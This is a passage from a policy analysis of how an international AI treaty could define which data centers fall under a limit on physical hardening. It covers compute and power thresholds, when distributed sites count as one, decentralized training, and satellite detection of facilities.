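MIRI's two-year figure for 16 chips and 10^24 FLOP is shorter because MIRI assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. On these assumptions, the two thresholds in Executive Order 14110 are well matched, since a cluster at the capacity threshold could complete a training run at the model threshold in about a month.

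Frontier training has moved beyond all three columns. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That would take 145 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents and four years on 10,000. Epoch AI also finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, the largest runs passed 10^27 FLOP during 2026, though developers often keep the totals secret. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than nine months on 100,000 H100-equivalents and nearly eight years on 10,000.

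A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is therefore too small to train a frontier model alone in a useful time, and a site with 100,000 is close to the minimum. The boundary is blurry because a developer can make up for a smaller cluster by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018 to longer training times. But there is a limit to how long a run can sensibly last, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms may finish first.

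### How many sites each line would cover

Worldwide AI capacity passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That capacity could fill 150 sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents, 1,500 sites of 10,000, or more than 900,000 clusters of 16. The actual numbers were lower because the largest sites hold several hundred thousand each, but companies have added a lot of capacity since January.

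Direct counts are incomplete but suggest the same conclusion. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with a total of about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, an average of roughly 190,000 per site. By September 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites, which it estimated held 44% of the world's AI capacity (*AI data centers*). A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would probably cover dozens of sites today, and a threshold of 10,000 perhaps several hundred.

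Most of these sites are commercial, and many do little or no frontier development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Even their share includes chips used to serve customers rather than to develop models. A capacity threshold therefore covers many sites because their owners, or a government, could redirect them to frontier development. That is defensible if the aim is to keep every potential superintelligence project vulnerable to sabotage, but it places the burden mainly on businesses that have no such project.

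A single threshold would also affect the United States and China very differently. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, now the world's largest. Colossus 1 set the single-site record at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has since doubled about every seven months. That growth would put Colossus 2 at around 1.3 million and Horinger at around 90,000. On that rough estimate, a threshold of 100,000 would let China fortify Horinger while covering American sites a tenth the size of Colossus 2, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. A threshold of 50,000 would cover Horinger, along with more American commercial sites.

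### Staying just below the line

Any sharp threshold gives builders a reason to stop just short of it. If the threshold were 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state could build a site with 90,000 and fortify it as heavily as it liked. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 32 days there, compared with 29 days at a site with 100,000.

The usual reply is to set the threshold well below the size that causes concern. MIRI set its ban on training runs at 10^24 FLOP partly to leave such a margin. If drafters were worried about sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents, they could set the threshold at 50,000. A site just below it would then take about twice as long as a 100,000-unit site to complete the same run, which would give rivals twice as much warning time, but the limit would also cover more harmless sites. A state could still link several sites that each stay below the threshold, unless the treaty counts their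 combined computing power.

### Adding chips later

A site can cross a computing-power threshold long after its building is finished. Colossus 1 grew from about 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025. If a treaty counted only installed chips, a company could build a hardened hall, open it with a small cluster and fill it later. Rival states could object once the site crossed the threshold, but the hardening would already be in place.

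Drafters could instead count designed capacity, meaning the most computing the site could hold given its floor space, power supply and cooling. The Commerce Department's proposal moved in this direction by covering planned clusters, but its six months' notice is too short for a limit on hardening. The largest AI data centers take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, so the walls could be up before anyone had to report the cluster. A treaty would need to cover a site from the start of construction or from the builder's permit application.

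Designed capacity is also hard to express in chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that chips' computing performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. A hall with enough power and cooling for 50,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 128,000 two years later with no change to the building. The treaty would have to specify which year's chips to assume.

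Builders would object that they often plan for growth that never comes. A company might reserve space and power for 100,000 H100-equivalents, install 20,000 and remain under the threshold for years. The treaty could release such a site from coverage if the owner permanently removed the spare power and cooling equipment. Inspectors could confirm that removal more easily than they could confirm that an owner was keeping a promise not to expand.

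### Chips missing from the definition

The H100 is already an old chip, and by January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, but it still works as a unit of measurement. The harder problem is deciding which chips to count. Scher and Thiergart use the criteria in American export controls, which identify advanced chips by total performance, performance density and whether the seller markets them for data centers. The American government has already had to revise these criteria.

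A computing-power threshold could miss gaming chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. Scher and Thiergart warn that future techniques might let someone pool large numbers of them for a training run, though they expect that whistleblowers or intelligence services would probably notice the attempt.

Exempting a site because its chips are sold for inference would be risky, even though many commercial sites use such chips only to answer customers' questions. Some of these chips cannot perform all the steps that training requires, but Scher and Thiergart think a highly capable state could probably get around this by passing the missing steps to other chips or approximating them.

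MIRI's drafters accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their definition includes hardware that an owner could effectively repurpose for AI, and it is based on the cluster's combined performance. They also added a memory test, so a cluster with as much memory as 16 H100s counts even if its chips are slower.

Such broad wording could cover unintended equipment at a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. This would be much less of a problem at 100,000, because nobody assembles that much computing power by accident. A few scientific supercomputers might qualify, and the parties could list them by name.

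### Better algorithms

The computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls over time as researchers find more efficient methods. Both MIRI's team and Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of a threefold fall each year. Scher and Thiergart point out that, at that rate, a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required about 1,000 in 2024.

This would severely weaken a limit on hardening. If a dangerous model requires a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents today, it would require about 33,000 in a year, 11,000 in two years, 3,700 in three and only 16 after about eight. Progress may also come in jumps. MIRI's notes cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and Thiergart add that progress could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

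MIRI's proposal would restrict research into better algorithms as well as training, because its drafters fear that widespread consumer computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous. The limit on hardening that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose would not restrict such research, so its threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved, or it would gradually miss more of the sites that matter.

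There is also an argument for raising the threshold. Better algorithms help everyone, and the developers with the most chips can use them to move further ahead. Scher and Thiergart note that if a policy covers only the most capable models at any given time, it may be enough to watch those who control the most computing power. The computing power of the largest single site doubles every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. A threshold that followed the largest sites would therefore rise about as fast as one tied to a fixed ability would fall, and after two years the two would differ by a factor of nearly 100.

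The choice depends on which danger the treaty is meant to prevent. If the parties fear that one state will gain a decisive lead, they should watch the largest sites and let the threshold rise. If they fear that someone will lose control of a superintelligence, the size of a rival's sites is irrelevant, and the threshold should fall as training requires less computing power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about both dangers.

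A rising threshold would cover a manageable number of sites but would stop covering older ones. Colossus 1 had the most computing power of any site in 2024 and is now far behind, so its owner could fortify it, even though better algorithms would let the same machines train a more capable model than they could when it opened. A falling threshold would keep such sites covered, but within a few years it would also cover university clusters. With a fixed threshold, unnecessary coverage and missed dangerous sites would both become more common, because more commercial sites would grow past the threshold while smaller sites below it became able to train dangerous models.

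### Revising the threshold on a schedule

Drafters of earlier rules expected their thresholds to need revision. Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to update its definitions regularly. Under MIRI's agreement, the head of the technical body could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

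A monitoring rule can change this quickly because a newly covered site only has to admit inspectors. But a change to a limit on hardening may make a finished building illegal, and the owner can't easily remove 30 meters of granite from above a server hall. If the treaty exempted existing buildings, states would have a strong reason to fortify as many smaller sites as possible before the threshold was lowered.

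A published schedule would reduce the problem. Builders could look up the threshold that would apply in five years and design for it, though a threshold of 100,000 that fell threefold each year would be about 400 by then. The parties could also let a hardened site comply by removing AI chips to get below the new threshold. Chips typically last a few years, so an owner could often do this by not replacing old ones. A bank could then keep its bunker and ordinary servers while moving most of its AI chips to an unprotected building.

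That would make a falling threshold workable, but the parties would still have to agree on each change the schedule did not cover. MIRI's version gives the United States and China a veto each, and a government with a fortified site just above a proposed new threshold would have an obvious reason to veto it.

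## When should several separate sites count as one?

Several sites should count as one if a single organization can direct their AI chips to the same project, even if it has not yet done so. Distance is a poor test, because companies already link campuses more than 1,000 kilometers apart to train models. Network capacity is also becoming a weaker test as researchers learn to train over slower connections. Without a minimum site size, however, a rule based on control would cover almost everything a large cloud company runs.

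If a treaty applied a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents to each building separately, a state could split 300,000 evenly among four neighboring buildings, join them by cable and fortify all four, because each would hold only 75,000. Executive Order 14110's single-data-center condition had the same weakness. Adding up everything a company owns would cover too much. Microsoft's cloud has over 400 data centers in 70 regions, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter*. The company's total is far above 100,000, so the limit would apply to every one of its data centers, including those that mostly handle email and company websites.

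### Training across distant campuses

In conventional training, groups of chips each process part of a batch of data and then share their results before starting the next batch. One slow connection delays all the chips. Developers therefore prefer to put all their chips on one campus, but some can no longer find enough land and power in one place.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes two sites that work together on "one complex job" over dedicated fiber-optic cables. They are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft has 120,000 miles of fiber for this network and plans to connect more sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. (Parameters are essentially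 a model's weights, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

Much larger projects look feasible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometer network. Each training step would take about five seconds. Signals would take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and links of 6 million gigabits per second could carry the results in about a fifth of a second. Training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

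Epoch AI still expects companies to choose large campuses where they can, since separate sites mean more permits, more engineering and more things that can fail. But if splitting adds so little to the cost, a per-building threshold could easily lead companies to split their campuses.

### Training over slow connections

Other methods reduce the need for fast links. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites periodically merge their changes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can take up to 500 training steps between merges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic between them by a factor of 500.

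A newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), also tolerates breakdowns, because each group of chips continues without waiting for the others. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, a system with eight independent groups spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training. The failures were random, whereas a saboteur would choose targets, but the same design should let a training run survive the loss of a whole site. Google DeepMind (2026) used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions.

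Sites can train a model together without having a common owner. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable chips could be paid to join over the internet. At least 70 participants contributed, with no more than 20 at a time. The model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model of similar size, on several standard tests and somewhat worse on others.

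TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that a later run, Orion-100B, used 48 Nvidia A100 chips, and calls it the largest publicly announced run of this kind. That is true by parameter count but probably not by computation, since 48 A100s would need about a year, even at full theoretical speed, to match the computation used to train Covenant-72B. *DiLoCoX* (2025) had already presented a method for training models above 100 billion parameters on separate clusters.

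| Project | Sites | Connection | Parameters | Cost of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design (not built) | 23, on a 4,800 km network | 6 million gigabits per second | 72 trillion | Up to 5% more time |
| Google DeepMind's four-region run | 4 American regions | 2–5 gigabits per second | 12 billion | No clear loss of quality in tests up to 9 billion parameters |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 participants at a time | 0.5 gigabits per second down, 0.11 up | 72 billion | About 5.5% of time spent communicating |
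| Orion-100B | 5 American data centers | Ordinary internet | 100 billion | About 35% slower |

When sites merge their changes less often, the model may learn less from the same amount of computing, which the last column does not account for. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as one. On the same curve, 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that these methods seem to work better as models grow, so the penalty may be smaller for a frontier model.

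Training runs over the internet are still far smaller than frontier runs. Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the largest such runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. It doubts that they will catch up this decade, because their organizers cannot gather enough chips. A government or a large company doesn't have that problem and could use the same methods to link big data centers it already controls.

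### Distance

A distance rule would add up all the AI chips within, say, 100 kilometers. This is easy to check from satellite images and would count the four neighboring buildings as one site. But it would also combine the data centers of competing companies in Ashburn, Virginia, where dozens of data centers serve unrelated customers within a few kilometers of one another. It would not combine Microsoft's linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

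A distance rule could also make matters worse by encouraging the layout that best protects a project from sabotage. Builders could escape the limit by placing sites far apart, which would also make them harder to disable together. Distance is more useful as a presumption for a single campus, where neighboring buildings under one operator could count as one site without further evidence.

### Common ownership or control

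Ownership is fairly easy to establish for large sites. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only around a dozen companies own most of the relevant data centers, however many buildings they spread their chips across. This rule would also cover each company's ordinary cloud business, which is a harmless network.

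The rule would not cover a strategic project that rents its computers. A government could lease capacity from ten companies, each below the threshold, and run one project across all ten. Leading developers already rely on other companies' buildings. For example, Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites serve OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own researchers. "Control" is therefore a better word than "ownership", if the treaty defines it as the power to decide what the chips do, including under a lease.

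The definition of control also needs a limit. Many governments can legally order private companies to serve national defense. If this power counted as control, every data center in such a country would be part of one site. The treaty could count only control that a government has exercised, through a contract, an order or a reserved share of capacity. But a government could still take over several fortified commercial sites later.

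### Network capacity

A network rule would count sites as one if their connections are fast enough for joint training. It would cover some harmless scientific networks. About 170 computing centers around the world share data from CERN's particle collider, many of them over very fast links, and a growing number have AI chips. The rule would also combine a cloud company's ordinary regions, which need fast links to copy customers' data.

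The rule would miss a strategic project that trains with little communication between sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its threshold at 25 gigabits per second because most homes and offices have slower connections. Google DeepMind needed at most a fifth of that to train a model across four regions. A frontier model might be a hundred times larger and generate more traffic, so this result doesn't prove that the threshold is too high for the largest runs. But the participants in Covenant-72B compressed their updates more than 146-fold and trained a model six times the size of Google's over far slower links.

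Network limits may work better as a condition for an exemption. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* discusses capping the connections between groups of chips so that owners can show outsiders how the chips are being used. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only enough outside capacity to send and receive text. Such a group could answer customers' questions but could not efficiently help train a large model. An operator that accepted such caps, and inspections to confirm them, could keep its site out of the total.

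### Joint use on one job

A joint-use rule comes closest to the actual concern, since it adds up sites that work together. The rule would have to be worded to exclude a consumer chatbot that sends each question to whichever region has idle chips. Dozens of regions may share that work, and a phrase like "networked to perform workloads together", from MIRI's draft, could easily include them.

Narrowing the rule to joint training would exclude too much. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempted answers and learns from the best ones. Producing the attempts is inference, which separate sites can do with little contact. In INTELLECT-2, a training run that the company Prime Intellect coordinated, the machines generating answers used four times as much computing as those updating the model, according to Epoch AI, so a rule that counted only the machines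 updating the model would have missed 80% of the total. Such a rule could also miss the project that Hendrycks and Khoja fear most, in which AI systems carry out research at many sites and exchange only their findings.

Joint use is also hard to prove. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that its draft already prohibited unregistered joint training but that an operator with a small cluster could deny taking part. Joint use also starts only after construction, when any hardening is already in place. The test under a limit on hardening should therefore be whether one organization could use the sites together, and evidence that it has done so should count as confirmation.

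### How American air-pollution law adds up installations

Air-pollution regulators have long faced a similar problem. Under one American permit program, a source that can emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year generally needs a special permit, so an owner can benefit by presenting one plant as several small ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts installations as a single source if they meet three conditions:

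- The same person or company controls them.
- They are on contiguous or adjacent properties.
- They belong to the same industrial grouping, which usually means that their codes in a standard list of industries start with the same two digits.

A well-known dispute over splitting concerned Summit Petroleum, which ran a gas plant in Michigan and about 100 wells that supplied it through pipelines from 500 feet to eight miles away. The plant's own emissions were just under the 100-ton limit, so counting even one well with it could put the total over. The EPA counted the plant and wells together because they depended on each other. In *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court disagreed two to one, ruling that "adjacent" means physically close, however closely the operations work together. The EPA later wrote a rule for oil and gas that combines sites if they share equipment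 and are within a quarter of a mile of each other.

Fiber-optic cables link data centers roughly as pipelines linked Summit's facilities. If a treaty used the word "adjacent", a government could make Summit's argument about data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and there might be no court to settle the dispute. Drafters who want sites that function together to count as one should say so explicitly.

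Installations count as one source only if they meet all three conditions, so an owner can have them counted separately by making sure they fail one. MIRI's draft instead combines chips that meet any one of its conditions. This makes splitting harder, but it could also make a cloud company's global network a single cluster.

The industry condition would be risky for AI. Commercial data processing and national security have different two-digit codes, so a military laboratory and a commercial data center working for it could count as separate sources. That would encourage states to use civilian sites as cover. The EPA partly avoids this problem by giving a support facility the same classification as the main activity it serves. A treaty could do the same for buildings that contain few AI chips but that a project depends on. In Douillard and colleagues' system, for example, ordinary processors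 merge the results from all the sites.

### Twenty small sites and an idle backup region

A builder could divide a 1-gigawatt project into twenty 50-megawatt sites across a large country. Epoch AI estimates that 300 megawatts can support about 1,530 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each with 72 chips, so a 50-megawatt site would hold about 18,000 chips. If each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, the whole project would have roughly 920,000 H100-equivalents, but each site would have only about 46,000, which is below a threshold of 100,000 or even 50,000.

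At the training speeds assumed earlier, one of these sites would need about 21 months for a run of 10^27 FLOP. All twenty working together would need about a month with fast links, or eight weeks if slower links raised the computing required by a factor of 1.8. Destroying one site would remove only 5% of the project's capacity.

Another case is a cloud company with 80,000 H100-equivalents in its main region and 80,000 more kept idle 1,000 kilometers away in case the main region fails. The four rules treat these cases differently.

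| Rule | Twenty 50-megawatt sites | Main region and idle backup |
|---|---|---|
| Within 100 kilometers | Twenty sites, none covered | Two sites, neither covered |
| Common control | One covered site | One covered site |
| Links above 25 gigabits per second | One covered site with fast links, possibly twenty uncovered ones without | Probably one covered site, because of the links used to copy data |
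| Joint use on one job | One covered site, but only after joint work starts | Two sites, neither covered while the backup is idle |

Only the control rule reliably covers the twenty sites before their builder can fortify them. Drafters could ignore sites below a minimum size so that the rule doesn't reach every small data center the same company runs. A minimum of 10,000 H100-equivalents would include all twenty sites and leave out a typical bank's AI servers. The builder could then split the project into more than 90 sites, but on Epoch AI's curve that would require about 2.4 times as much computing if the sites relied on slow links. A lower minimum would give more protection but cover more small businesses. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites with as few as 5,000 chips, and Baker and colleagues want verification to rule out large decentralized collections of chips as well as hidden data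 centers.

Counting the twenty sites as one would stop the builder from hardening or concealing them, but rivals would still have to attack many places to stop the project. Reducing the number of places would require a separate limit on dispersal.

The backup region is a harder case because the company could reasonably object that it never intends to use both sets of chips at once. But idle chips can join a training run quickly. Douillard and colleagues added groups of chips partway through training a 2-billion-parameter model. Temporarily quadrupling the number of groups cut training time by 38%, with little change in the model's test scores. Large reserves of idle AI chips are also unusual. At Epoch AI's figure of $3 million per rack, the company's backup equipment would cost about $1.3 billion, so most operators would rent out the spare capacity.

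Standby AI chips should therefore count in full, but archives and standby sites without AI chips should not count. The company could keep its backup region but not bury or hide it. Chips that start only in an emergency should not be exempt, because a rival's attack on the main region would be such an emergency.

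## Can electricity use identify the covered sites?

Electricity use is a good way to find very large data centers but a poor way to tell which of them develop AI. A big site needs power and cooling equipment that outsiders can see, and its builder has to plan the power supply before installing any chips. But ordinary cloud data centers and cryptocurrency mines can use as much power, and each new generation of chips does more computing with the same amount of electricity.

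### Substations, generators and cooling units

A threshold in megawatts is easier to apply to an unbuilt site than one in H100-equivalents, because the builder must size the electrical and cooling systems in advance, whichever chips it later buys. Some of the figures are public. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its data center catalog, American data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permits can show the number of generators and the capacity of each.

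Satellite images are a second source. Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. It then estimates the site's power from the type, number and size of the cooling units. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI used its model to estimate their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

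Images can also expose false or outdated claims. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had finished the steel structures of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, but images from that month show incomplete foundations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when its operator had been offered permits for 15.

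Epoch AI's power estimates are too rough to settle a close case. It expects 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site that it puts at 100 megawatts could easily be using from 71 to 140. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A treaty would therefore need declared figures, with satellite images as a check against large misstatements.

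### Four ways to count megawatts

A threshold of "100 megawatts" is ambiguous unless the drafter specifies what to measure. For example, a site's computers might be able to use 100 megawatts, with cooling, lighting and electrical losses bringing the total to 140.

| Measure | What it counts | Example site |
|---|---|---|
| Computing load | The most that the servers, storage and network equipment can use | 100 MW |
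| Grid connection | The most the site can draw from the public grid | 140 MW, or none if the site has its own power plant |
| Installed capacity | The combined rating of the power equipment, including spares | 280 MW with two complete power systems |
| Measured use | What the whole site uses on average | 84–112 MW |

The last row is based on Epoch AI's finding that AI data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. With a threshold of 120 megawatts, the treaty would cover this site under only two of the four measures.

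Installed capacity is the least suitable measure because it makes reliable sites look bigger. A payment company's data center with two complete power systems would count as twice the size of an AI cluster that uses the same power but has no spare system. Backup generator capacity is also becoming a worse guide to the size of the largest AI data centers, because it is increasingly far below their peak demand.

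An owner could stay under a threshold based on measured electricity use by leaving chips idle, then switch them on after fortifying the building. Computing load avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how hard the owner runs the machines. It also avoids counting spare power equipment.

### Power thresholds in European and British law

Lawmakers already use computing load to decide which data centers to regulate. Since 2024, the European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing load to report their energy performance. The threshold is low, equivalent to a few hundred H100s, because the directive aims to save energy. It exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. This exemption is reasonable in an energy law, but a limit on hardening that copied it would exempt a military AI project.

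In November 2025 the British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. Most data centers would come under the bill at 1 megawatt of computing load, but those that a company runs solely for its own needs would do so only at 10 megawatts. The bill would require operators to manage risks to their systems and report serious incidents. The higher threshold makes sense for that purpose because a failure at a company's private data center affects fewer outside customers.

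The distinction would be backwards for a limit on hardening, because an AI developer that trains models in its own building might qualify for the higher threshold, while a colocation data center full of small businesses' servers would face the lower one. The British bill also aims to make data centers more resilient, and a limit on hardening would restrict some ways of doing that. These laws show that governments can define computing load and collect figures on it, but their thresholds were set for other purposes.

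### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can usually find data centers of about 10 megawatts or more if nobody is trying to hide them. They equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look like that of other buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Data centers above this power worldwide |
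|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on so small a building | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | No direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

The counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim and include data centers with no AI chips. The range for sites above 10 megawatts is a 70% confidence interval and is probably too low, because the data omitted many Chinese sites and companies' private data centers.

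Equating 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100s also leaves out most of the power for cooling. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that an H100 accounts for about 1 kilowatt in its server and 1.6 kilowatts with cooling. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would draw 16 megawatts from the grid.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be lower than 10. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the sample contained or how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers. They acknowledge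 that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Recognizing data centers in a prepared sample is also easier than searching a whole country. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, analysts probably cannot reliably find even very large data centers unless they already know roughly where to look, because the buildings can look too generic. The report describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual.

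Epoch AI's catalog is much larger than Clymer's sample, but it doesn't test whether sites can be found from scratch either, because Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or earlier research and uses images to confirm the details. The catalog now covers 96 AI data centers with a combined computing load of 15.1 gigawatts. Most are in the United States, where permits and local news are plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that the 96 sites held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The missing capacity is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and says that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

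If a state conceals a site, detection becomes less certain at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A power threshold of 10 megawatts is therefore near the lowest that rivals could hope to check from outside, and they could check one of 100 megawatts considerably more reliably.

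### What 100 megawatts can run

The computing capacity of a 100-megawatt site depends on its chips. According to Parshall, a server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. A computing load of 100 megawatts can therefore support about 69,000 H100s.

The other rows in the table below show Epoch AI's estimate of each site's computing capacity divided by its computing load. The last row uses the third-quarter 2028 projection from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

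| Chips | H100-equivalents per 100 MW | Computing load of 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 69,000 | 145 MW |
| Amazon's New Carlisle site, Indiana | 79,000 | 127 MW |
| Google Omaha today | 84,000 | 119 MW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 118,000 | 85 MW |
| OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas | 124,000 | 81 MW |
| Google Omaha in 2028 (projected) | 229,000 | 44 MW |

At Abilene, 100 megawatts runs 1.8 times as much computing as it would with H100s. By 2028, the Omaha site could have more than three times as much computing capacity per megawatt as a site full of H100s. Epoch AI expects Omaha's computing capacity to grow about 4.5-fold while the electricity used for computing there grows by only two-thirds.

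Power also does not reliably show which of today's sites has more computing capacity. New Carlisle has the largest computing load in Epoch AI's catalog, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts but 36% more computing capacity. A 1,000-megawatt threshold meant to cover only the site with the most computing capacity would cover New Carlisle instead of Colossus 2.

Under a fixed power threshold, a site could hold more computing capacity each year without being covered. If performance per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, the estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, the computing capacity of today's 100-megawatt site will need only 10 megawatts in about five years. If better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, then in about 18 months a training run that needs 100 megawatts today could be done just as quickly with 10 megawatts,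 the size at which Clymer's program starts to fail.

Drafters could lower the power threshold on a schedule to keep up with more efficient chips. But most data centers have few AI chips, and a lower threshold would cover more of these data centers even though their ability to train a frontier model had not increased.

### Harmless sites above the threshold

Cloud data centers cause the most errors, because a site that stores photographs and runs company websites can have the same substations, generators and cooling towers as one that trains models. A 10-megawatt threshold for all data centers could cover more than a thousand sites, many with no significant AI capacity. Drafters could count only the power that AI chips use, but inspectors would then have to identify and count the chips. They could calculate the site's computing capacity directly from that count, so the power figure would add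 little.

Cryptocurrency mines are similar in scale to AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and that the largest individual sites reached 500 megawatts. The mines' combined capacity is about half that of all the AI data centers in Epoch AI's catalog. The specialized chips that mine bitcoin cannot train AI models, so a mine that keeps them is harmless. But its power supply is valuable to AI companies, and some mining companies have converted sites for AI. Any exemption for a mine would have to end before its conversion began.

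Heavy industry should cause fewer false identifications. Parshall estimates that about fifty American industrial sites use an average of at least 150 megawatts. They include refineries, steel mills, chemical complexes and semiconductor plants, and these industries publish a great deal about their operations. A treaty can exclude them by applying only to data centers, although inspectors might need to check that a factory did not also house a large computing cluster.

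Under MAIM, these errors could lead to sabotage as well as unnecessary paperwork. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistakes this for a surge toward superintelligence, and activates plans for sabotage. A cluster of new substations would be even more ambiguous than the chips, because it could supply almost anything.

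### Private power plants and small sites

A rule based on the grid connection would miss a data center that generates its own electricity. This gap is serious because commercial developers increasingly want to build private power plants, so the lack of a large grid connection would not be suspicious in itself. Counting power from every source would close the gap. Computing load does this because it measures the electricity the computers can use, whatever its source.

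Announcements don't reliably show how many such sites will exist. *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, a newsletter from the market-data firm Cleanview, describes a large off-grid project that its developer listed as under construction. Satellite images had shown no noticeable building work for months because the developer had not found a tenant. This is another reason for a treaty to cover sites from the time they receive a permit or construction starts.

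Counting the combined electricity use of sites under common control would cover a project split among small sites, but rivals would still have to find those sites. Satellites could probably detect 50-megawatt sites, but finding much smaller ones would require help from electricity companies.

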